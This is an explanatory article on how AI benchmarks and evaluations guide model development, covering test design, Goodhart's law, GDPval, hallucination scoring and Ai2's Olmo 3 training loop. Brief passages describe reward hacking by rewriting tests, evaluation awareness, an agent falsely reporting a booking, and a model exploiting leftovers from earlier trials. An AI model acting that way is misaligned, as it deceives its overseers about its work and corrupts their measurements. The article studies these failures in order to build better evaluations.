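# Hill climbing on benchmarks: how building evaluations improves AI models, and how it misleads

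## What benchmarks, evaluations and hill climbing are

An evaluation, or eval, is a test of an AI system. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models. Large language models are programs that read and write text, and their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Companies that build these models run evaluations throughout development. They change something, run the test again, and keep the change if the score rises. Engineers call this hill climbing. It improves a model only to the extent that a higher score means a better model, which can fail to be true in several ways.

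### The parts of an evaluation

Each test case in an evaluation has three parts: a task, an environment to work in, and a grader that scores the result. Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, which builds evaluations, describes these parts in the company's recorded discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. His colleague Ege Erdil gives the example of a website whose password box accepts at most eight characters, where somebody wants to raise the limit to sixteen.

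The task is the written instruction to make that change. The environment is a copy of the website's code on a machine where the model can open and edit files and run programs. The grader could be a short script that runs after the model finishes. It would submit a 16-character password, which the page should accept, and a 17-character one, which the page should refuse. The model gets 1 for the task if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

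Erdil thinks five or six test inputs are enough to tell whether such a small change works, but a whole login page would need more. He describes a user who accidentally pastes a huge document into the password box and makes the site hang. A script that tries only short passwords would give full marks to code with that fault, because the score covers only what the grader checks.

A second language model or a person can also act as the grader instead of a script, for example to judge an essay or a conversation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. If a benchmark has 100 tasks like the password box and the model passes 62 of them, its score is 62.

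A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory while it works on a task. Anthropic calls it an "agent harness" to distinguish it from the system that runs the tests and adds up the results. A test of an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) measures the model and the harness together, so the same model can get different scores in different harnesses.

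A model changes during development, and a checkpoint is a saved version of it at one point in training. Erdil says that for every model a lab releases there are hundreds of unreleased internal checkpoints, and the lab needs scores for those too. The public sees only a small fraction of the scores that the lab uses to guide its work.

### Training data, test data and held-out data

A model that has seen the test questions can answer them from memory. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, which they may use however they like, and a test set, which they use to compare models. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1998, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in its most common version.

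The reason for the split is statistical. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the test score as an estimate. For a model $f$ and a test set of $n$ items, the error that the benchmark reports is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the penalty for the model's answer to item $i$, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. What people want to know is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell]$, the average penalty over all the inputs of that kind that the model might ever meet. The reported error is a fair estimate of the expected error under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, the test items must be independent draws from one and the same population, and there must be enough of them.

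Hill climbing can violate the independence condition even if nobody trains on the test set. If the team looks at the test score after every change and keeps the changes that raise it, the model comes to depend on the test data through the team's choices. If the score then exceeds what the model would get on fresh tasks of the same kind, the excess is test-set overfitting. The usual safeguard is a held-out set, tasks that developers use neither for training nor for making decisions during development. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, had one. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that Netflix kept about three million ratings secret, using half for the running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner. Contestants could tune their systems to the leaderboard for nearly three years, but they got no feedback from the ratings that decided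 the million-dollar prize.

Contamination is a cruder failure, in which the test tasks or their answers are in the training data. A careful researcher could rule this out with MNIST, but language models train on huge crawls of the web, where popular benchmarks are published. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out that testers no longer know what a model was trained on, and compares the result to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not.

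A benchmark also becomes less useful as its headroom shrinks. Headroom is the distance between the best score so far and the highest score attainable. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to that maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, error rates ranged from 12% down to 0.7%, so researchers could learn a good deal about which methods worked. Freiesleben and Zezulka put current accuracy at about 99.87%, which leaves room for improvement on only about 13 images out of 10,000.

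### Hill climbing as a search

In computer science, hill climbing is a simple search procedure. It starts with one possible solution, tries a few small changes, keeps the best of them if it beats the current solution, and repeats until none of the changes is an improvement.

Suppose a coding model scores 62 on a benchmark. The team tests three changes separately. Rewording an instruction raises the score to 63, tightening the limit on the model's working time lowers it to 61, and adding a batch of training data raises it to 65. The team keeps the extra data and tests three more changes separately, starting from 65. The model scores 62 with a new tool for editing files, 64 with training examples that show how to use that tool, and 65 with a larger memory. None of these changes beats 65, so the search ends.

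A team that tests changes one at a time and keeps only those that raise the score can get stuck at a local peak, a point higher than everything one step away but not necessarily the highest there is. Suppose a new tool lowers the score because the model has never learned to use it, and new training examples lower the score because they teach the model to call a tool that its harness lacks. Even if the two together would raise the score to 72, the team would not find out, because it discarded each one separately. It could test changes in pairs, temporarily accept a lower score, or start over from a different model, but these all require more runs. For example, 20 candidate changes need only 20 individual tests but form 190 pairs.

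The toy run treats every score as exact, but with real scores a rise from 62 to 63 may be luck. It also assumes that the test measures the right thing. A local peak is a shortcoming of the search, so it can trap a team even when the test is perfect. A bad test is a separate problem, because the search may keep raising the score without improving the model.

A test used for hill climbing has to leave room for improvement. Anthropic advises teams to build capability evals from tasks the system mostly fails, which gives them "a hill to climb", and to also run regression evals made of tasks it already passes nearly every time. A drop in the regression score shows that a change has broken something elsewhere.

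### Two levels of optimisation

Training is also a search, nested inside the one researchers conduct. Max Niederman, Mechanize's head of quality, describes two levels. At the outer level, researchers use evaluation scores to choose training methods, data and settings. At the inner level, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely.

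A task with a grader whose score updates the weights is a training environment. It has the same three parts as a test case, as Yang notes, and the difference lies in the use. If the password box belongs to an evaluation, its 1 or 0 goes into a table that a researcher reads. If it belongs to a training environment, the 1 or 0 goes to the algorithm. (This kinship is what allows developers to turn tests into rewards.)

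Niederman estimates that the outer loop uses perhaps hundreds of samples from an evaluation, and the inner loop many orders of magnitude more. But Erdil says a single evaluation task may well run more often than a single training task, because labs repeat it dozens of times to detect small differences between checkpoints, while training needs variety and may use each task only a couple of times. Mechanize concludes that labs should and do pay more for each evaluation task than for each training task. The company builds evaluations, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between the two loops does not depend on it.

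Niederman adds users as a possible outermost tier. They choose among perhaps six or ten models, mostly by looking at scores others have published.

A faulty grader does harm at both levels, but people are more likely to catch it at the outer one. A researcher can read the code that the winning checkpoint wrote and see that it passes the checks by a trick, while the training algorithm receives only the score.

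### How shared benchmarks became the normal way of working

The word "benchmark" comes from computer hardware, where, as *More than Marketing?* (2024) recounts, benchmarks helped buyers choose between machines. In AI the practice took hold through speech recognition. By the mid-1980s American agencies were reluctant to fund the field because its researchers kept promising more than they delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a solution. In his 1986 speech programme, the national standards institute prepared shared datasets, and he judged the research teams by their results on them. One of these datasets was TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded utterances from 630 speakers, which first appeared in 1988 and already had separate training and test portions. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist quoted in *Datasets*, says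 that the scheme "enabled hill climbing" and that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. The practice then spread to other language research. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that a paper with an evaluation section was unusual in the early 1990s and a paper without one was unusual ten years later. In computer vision, the major contest was the ImageNet challenge, held yearly from 2010 to 2017. Its core was a set of roughly a million images in 1,000 classes, and it became the proving ground for deep neural networks. Researchers now test language models in the same way, with benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. This chronology does not establish whether the benchmarks caused the progress they recorded.

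### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A benchmark score is a measure that stands in for something developers cannot observe directly, such as how useful a model is to programmers. Hill climbing puts pressure on that score by making it a target.

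In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways the link between a goal $G$ and its proxy $M$ can fail. These often occur together, but it is useful to distinguish them because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The proxy equals the goal plus an error, $M = G + \varepsilon$, and whoever selects for a high $M$ selects partly for a high error. A team that picks the best-scoring of fifty checkpoints picks partly for luck. If quality and error both follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and the error averages zero, then the expected quality of a checkpoint with score $m$ is

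$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(m - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all checkpoints. With equal variances, an average of 62 and a winner at 66, the best guess for the winner's true level is 64. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, because the winner is still likely to be better than average. *On Goodhart's law* finds that the mildness depends on the shape of the error. When very large errors are common enough, more so than very large differences in quality, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top scores, and picking the highest score is then actively harmful. A grader with a rare loophole that pays full marks for no work is probably closer to that case than to the normal one.

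Extremal Goodhart appears when selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to model quality no longer holds. For example, if 3 of every 100 answer keys in a benchmark are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97. Up to 97, a rising score can mean a better model, but a model can score higher only by reproducing the errors. Correcting the answer keys would fix this, but running more trials would not.

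In causal Goodhart, the developer's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies graders that are themselves trained models, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long. A grader that has learned this correlation gives longer answers higher scores, and a team that trains a model against it gets longer answers that are no more informative.

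Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. For example, a vendor who knows that customers choose by a public benchmark can train its model on the test answers. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The other party may also be the model itself. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task, as when a coding model rewrites the tests so that they pass. This is adversarial if the model manipulates the measure to pursue some other goal. If the model merely drifted into the habit during training, the extremal or causal variant fits better. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would make such manipulation easier, because the model could behave differently for the grader than in use.

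## Building an evaluation that a model can be improved against

Many of the failures that hill climbing exposes come from choices made in building the test, such as a vague instruction or a grader that rejects correct answers. Most published advice on avoiding these failures comes from companies that sell models or evaluations, and it is based on experience, with few controlled experiments.

### Finding tasks

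Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. If the product already has users, the team can find these failures in its bug tracker and support queue, and start with the ones that hurt users most. Before launch, the team can use the checks that developers already run by hand. A small set is enough at first because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, but detecting small effects takes far more tasks.

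OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for companies that use its models, recommends reading 50 to 100 outputs of an early version of the system and sorting the errors by type and frequency. It also recommends that people who know the work (salespeople, if the system answers sales emails) write down great outputs for a few dozen typical inputs. The team can later compare a grader's verdicts with these examples.

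If the tasks come from real failures, a higher score probably means fewer problems for users. But users mostly report severe faults and rarely explain them, so their reports are a skewed sample. OpenAI advises adding cases that are rare but have serious consequences, and inventing them if necessary.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Ege Erdil of Mechanize points out that every language model would score zero on a benchmark for picking up a microphone, so no change to the model could raise its score. He looks for tasks at the edge of what a model can do by trying to use it for something, noticing where it falls short, and asking how a program could measure the shortfall. The tasks have to get harder as models improve. A year earlier, he says, builders of software tasks could give the model a list of precise requirements, or even scrape ready-made tests from public code. Models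 now follow such lists too well for those tasks to be useful, so builders have to leave some of the thinking to the model, as a manager does when asking an engineer for a feature. This makes grading harder because more results are acceptable.

### Writing the task and its environment

Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt and could pass the task themselves. If the password task from the previous section said only "allow longer passwords", one expert would accept a limit of twelve characters and another would not. Their disagreement would add noise to the score that no improvement to the model could remove.

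Everything the grader checks should be clear from the instruction. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, showed that a model can write a working script and still fail if the task doesn't say where to put it and the tests look in one particular place. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found a worse case in its own benchmark. In several tasks, the instruction was to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required the model to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it, so a team that used those tasks to improve a model would have been selecting for ignoring instructions.

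A reference solution, which is a known working answer that passes all the graders, catches many of these errors. It proves that the task can be solved and that the graders accept at least one correct result. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is more often broken than too hard. The rule is less reliable for tasks chosen because models cannot do them yet, so a reference solution is the better check for those.

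Faults of this kind can change a score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced the expected number exactly. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the tasks, the grader and the harness all changed, the two scores do not show how much each change contributed. A lab also has more reason to look for faults that lower its own model's score than for faults that raise it.

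Each trial should also start from a clean copy of the environment, because leftovers from one attempt can help the next. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the stored history of code changes from previous trials. If the machine runs short of memory, many trials fail together for a reason unrelated to the model. And if the test harness differs much from the one in the product, the team is tuning the model for a system that customers don't use.

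### Choosing a grader

Code is the cheapest and fastest grader and gives the same result every time, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A model grader handles free-form answers better, but it costs more and its results vary between runs. Human experts set the standard for both, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore recommends code where possible, models where necessary, and people mainly to check the other two. It also recommends giving a model grader a separate rubric for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

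The choice of what to check matters as much as the choice of grader. A booking agent can write that it has booked a flight when it has not, so the grader should look for the reservation in the database. Anthropic also warns against requiring a specific sequence of steps, since models often find valid routes the designer did not foresee. In one airline task, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The airline might object to it, so the task's author would have to decide whose interests the score should reflect.

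Partial credit helps when a task has several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails at the first step, and a team can only use that difference to improve the model if the score reflects it. The team also has to decide whether success over repeated trials means passing at least once or every time. A model that passes 75% of the time passes at least one of three independent trials with probability $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 98\%$ and all three with probability $0.75^3 \approx 42\%$. The first measure suits a tool that proposes several solutions for a person to choose from, and the second suits an agent that deals with customers unsupervised.

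Evaluation builders still need to read transcripts, the full records of the trials, to see whether a failed attempt was a real mistake or a correct solution that the grader rejected. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until somebody has read some of the transcripts.

### Balanced task sets and the two kinds of suite

If every task in a set calls for a web search, a model that searches for everything gets full marks. Anthropic faced this problem while building search into its Claude chatbot, so it wrote both tasks that need a search, such as finding the weather, and tasks that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With 50 of each, a model that always searches would score 50 out of 100. Finding the right balance still took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evaluation.

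A capability suite has less room to measure improvement as the model gets better. Once the model reliably passes a task, Anthropic moves that task to the regression suite, where it can detect little except a decline in performance, and the capability suite needs a harder task to replace it.

Teams may misjudge a new model if they keep testing it on tasks that have become too easy. Qodo, a code-review company, tested Opus 4.5 by giving it a single attempt at short coding problems. The company was unimpressed at first because these tests did not capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. It then built a new evaluation in which the model works as an agent.

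### Why some evaluations succeed

A well-built test may have no influence if nobody uses it. In *Successful language model evals*, Jason Wei counts an evaluation as successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. Wei, who made two popular benchmarks, lists seven mistakes that keep other evaluations from succeeding.

Three of them make the measurement unreliable. With too few examples, the score fluctuates between checkpoints, so Wei recommends at least 1,000. If the answer key has too many errors, people stop trusting the result. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, once an apparent mistake by GPT-4 was more likely to be an error in the key than a real mistake. Faulty grading also makes people distrust the result.

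Two other mistakes make an evaluation a burden to use. The first version of HELM, a broad evaluation from Stanford, had too many metrics, and BIG-Bench, a collection of very varied tasks, was painful to run. The remaining mistakes are choosing tasks that nobody cares about, such as closing parentheses correctly, and choosing tasks that models master too soon.

Wei's 1,000 examples and Anthropic's 20 to 50 tasks suit different needs. Wei has in mind a researcher comparing neighbouring checkpoints of a model, while Anthropic has in mind a product team whose early changes have obvious effects. Wei's insistence on a single number is more debatable. One number makes it easy to decide whether to keep a change, but it can hide that the change helped one ability and harmed another. His criterion also measures adoption, which depends partly on promotion. He advises authors to run their test on other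 people's models and to win over managers, who will then ask their staff to use it.

### Tasks that are easy to check

In 2025 Wei went further and connected evaluation to training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as proposing a new diet, which anybody can do, though showing that it works takes years. Writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program in advance can make checking easier.

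His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by quality, beyond right and wrong.

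This is because a training algorithm can then make many adjustments to the model, each based on plenty of information. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar claim and uses it to explain why models improve faster in mathematics and code than in creative and strategic work.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also says that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks and cannot show how quickly models would have learned them. The "law" is a plausible rule of thumb, but nobody can test whether the relationship is proportional without a scale for verifiability. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to the two-way split, comparing it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter on that post expects AI to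 take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

Mechanize's GBA Eval shows a further difficulty. It gives a model 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. The emulator is a program that imitates the Nintendo handheld console so that its games run on a computer. The console is deterministic, so the same game with the same button presses always produces the same sequence of images. Anyone can therefore check an emulator by comparing its images with those of a perfect reference, which the models also had access to while they worked.

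They made little use of it. Most tested only whether a game started, without pressing any buttons. The more careful ones, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pressed a few buttons to get past the start menu, but no model played a game. Their emulators typically started games well but did badly once play began. These are a vendor's observations about its own product. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better.

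The models could have checked any behaviour, but they failed to identify the ones that mattered. Anyone who writes a grader has the same problem. A script that compared only the first few seconds of each game would have given these emulators high marks. Erdil says that some faults in such software appear once in a million images and others once in a billion, and that developers find the rarest ones through bug reports from many players. So even when a task is fully checkable, someone still has to decide which situations to check. This does not refute Wei, whose claim is about training. A training environment that graded long stretches of play might well teach models to handle them.

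### GDPval: turning paid work into tasks

Much professional work has no reference to compare with. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a benchmark from such work. The company took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and, from each, picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

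Professionals from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them.

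To grade a model, experts in the occupation compare its work with a human's, without labels, and say which they prefer. For the main results, each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each takes more than an hour, so grading one model takes more than 1,980 hours of expert time. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Many of these tasks would therefore fail Anthropic's two-expert test, because professionals differ about what good work looks like and not because the tasks were carelessly written. OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That is close to the human figure, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the model a full substitute for expert graders.

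At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with work that experts judged as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A single preference rate mixes these qualities, and Wei warns that in all comparisons of this type, one cannot be sure how much style counts relative to correctness. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

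Arora's blog post *GDPVAL* (December 2025) gives GPT-5.2 a win rate of 70.9% against the professionals, a figure that predates GPT-6 Astra. As scores approach 100%, the comparison with humans will leave little room to measure further improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues propose replacing the human work with a strong model's work when this happens.

They also did some hill climbing on the benchmark, without changing GPT-5's weights. The model lost many comparisons because of formatting errors, so they wrote a prompt that told it to turn its files into images and inspect them. It did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

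A win rate says less about savings than it may seem to. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models finish the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. But somebody has to check the work. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues assume that an expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is not good enough. The model takes about 4.5 minutes, the review takes 109, the human version takes 404, and the model's win rate is 39%. The expected time is then

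$$4.5 + 109 + (1 - 0.39) \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

which is only 1.12 times faster than doing the work without the model.

The benchmark also leaves out much of professional work. Its prompts specify nearly everything, while people at work often have to figure out what the task is. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. The win rate also counts every loss equally, even though experts judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses to be catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

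### How the scoring rule shapes the model

The penalty for a wrong answer is also a design choice, and it can change which model scores highest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, persist partly because most benchmarks reward guessing.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test's author chooses. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer if its expected score is above zero:

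$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

So answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points (the 2025 text misprints it as 2). At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so the model should answer. Plain right-or-wrong scoring has no penalty ($t = 0$), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining even with a 1% chance of being right.

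| Confidence | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −6.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*Expected score for answering; abstaining always scores 0.*

Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting a quarter right. If only correct answers count, the guesser scores 70 and the abstaining model scores 60, so a team that keeps whatever raises the score will keep the guesser. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the abstaining model still scores 60, but the guesser scores $60 + 10 - 90 = -20$.

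Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They trace the origin of hallucinations to when a model first learns to predict text, because some facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, they expect a model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They use the scoring rule to explain why later training does not remove such errors. Guessing certainly maximises a plain accuracy score, but it is harder to say how much of the hallucination in actual models comes from this incentive, and the 2025 paper has no training experiment that would isolate its effect.

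They propose stating the penalty in the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can adjust to it. They think extra tests for hallucination would do little as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under plain scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a team that went by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method beat the unmodified model at every penalty from 0 to 9, though at zero penalty the researchers changed it to choose the better of the two answers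 instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that stating the scoring rule can change whether a useful method scores as an improvement, but the researchers did not train a model under the new rule.

It also showed that stating the penalty does not make models cautious enough. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

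Developers seem able to reduce the problem in more recent models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, reports that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on its AA-Omniscience test was 51%, down from 92%, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that change would not have appeared on a leaderboard that showed only accuracy. The cause is unclear from these figures, and OpenAI may have changed much else in training.

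Choosing $t$ still requires judging how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, so no single penalty suits every question. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad, so it fits short factual questions better than a biography with one wrong date. A benchmark that always used $t = 0.9$ would also be one-sided, because it would never test whether a model will make a reasonable guess when the user wants one.

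## Running the loop of change, test and selection

Once a laboratory has a suite of evaluations, it can use the scores to decide what goes into its next model. Companies that sell models publish little about how they do this. The best public record comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which releases the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its models along with the finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built a family of such models in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

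### One turn of the loop

In pretraining, Olmo 3 learned to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, mostly from the web. In midtraining, it learned from another 100 billion tokens, with a far larger share of mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training turned this base model into an assistant. Ai2 tested changes at every stage, but the midtraining loop is the easiest to follow.

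Each turn started from a baseline checkpoint and a proposed change, usually a new dataset. Testing every dataset with a full 100-billion-token run would have taken too much compute, so the team ran small trials. It typically trained the checkpoint on a mixture of 5 billion tokens from the new dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text. It also trained a copy of the checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, because extra training can raise scores regardless of the data. The difference between the two models' scores showed what the dataset added.

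The team then scored both models on its suite. A dataset of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions raised the average on non-science multiple-choice tests by just over 2 points compared with web text alone. The team kept one of five synthetic datasets from a collection called Nemotron and dropped the other four, which did worse than natural text. For mathematics alone, it ran more than 80 trials on 25 sources and kept five of the sources.

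The team did not always choose the option with the highest score. The public dataset SwallowCode raised the score on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, by 10.3 points. The team wanted data with a more permissive licence, so it made its own version, which raised the score by only 5.0 points in the same kind of trial. It used its own version anyway, and in a larger trial, 12.5 billion tokens of that data raised the score by 13.5 points.

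Datasets that help separately may not help together, so Ai2 combined the promising ones in integration tests, each a full training run on a candidate mix of 100 billion tokens. It ran five major rounds of these tests, each time keeping the strong sources and adding new ones. It also gave the resulting models a quick round of post-training and tested them as assistants, since a gain in the base model is of little use if it disappears after post-training.

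A higher average can also hide losses on individual tasks, so a regression check looks at each task separately. When Ai2 optimised the proportions of topics in its web text, small test models got worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The largest loss was smaller than the average gain, and the team adopted the new proportions.

For the final midtraining of the 32-billion-parameter model, the team trained two copies in parallel, merged them by combining their weights into a single model, and then used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. In post-training, the team had to choose settings as well as data. For the first step, it tried four learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the choice.

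Besides running benchmarks, commercial laboratories still ask people to choose between two models' answers, to capture what benchmarks cannot measure. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and teaches a course on post-training, describes this practice in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. He gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost the same headline scores. People found the differences, such as how the models behaved over long tasks, by using them.

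The last decision is whether to release the model. Ege Erdil of Mechanize says that a lab waits until it is satisfied with a checkpoint's performance, because preparing a model for millions of users is expensive. A lab also cannot serve 200 models at once, because its machines work efficiently only when they process many requests for the same model at the same time.

### Why one release takes hundreds of scored checkpoints

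The 80 trials for mathematics each produced a model to score, and mathematics was only one of the areas Ai2 wanted to improve. To choose the proportions of its pretraining data, the team trained many tiny models with 30 million weights, each on a different mix. As a rule of thumb, it trained five models per category of data, so 24 web topics would require 120 models. It used the scores to fit a formula for each task that predicted how a model trained on any other mix would score, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average across tasks.

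Erdil describes something similar inside commercial labs, where different people try different training methods in parallel and merge the results, so the lab has a slightly different model every day. Each change could make the model worse, and a team without evaluation scores might pursue a failing method for a long time.

The cost of training the final model excludes most of this work. Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Ai2 had already developed the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, and it spent most of those 56 days applying it.

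Testing so many checkpoints requires cheap evaluations. Lambert cites an estimate that a thorough run of a modern suite of agent tasks can cost more than $100,000. At $100,000 a run, scoring 200 checkpoints would cost $20 million.

### A suite for decisions about small models

Small models are cheap to train and test, but they often do no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. A helpful change and a harmful one can then get the same score. Ettinger and colleagues get around this by measuring how probable the model considers the correct answer, even if it would never give that answer itself:

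$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

A lower score is better. Suppose the correct answer is a five-letter word, which takes 5 bytes. A model that gives it a probability of 1/1024 scores $10/5 = 2$ bits per byte. If new training data raises the probability to 1/256, the score falls to $8/5 = 1.6$. The model would still almost never produce the word, so its accuracy would stay near zero, but the team can see that the data helped.

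Such a measure is useful only if it predicts how larger models will do. The team checked this with 25 models trained at different scales and 70 models from other developers, then built two suites from the results. The team uses the Easy suite, scored in bits per byte, for decisions on models with up to about a billion weights, and the Main suite, which uses ordinary scores, for midtraining and the final pretraining run. Bits per byte requires a correct answer to compare with, so it can't be used to judge whether an agent found its own way to finish a task.

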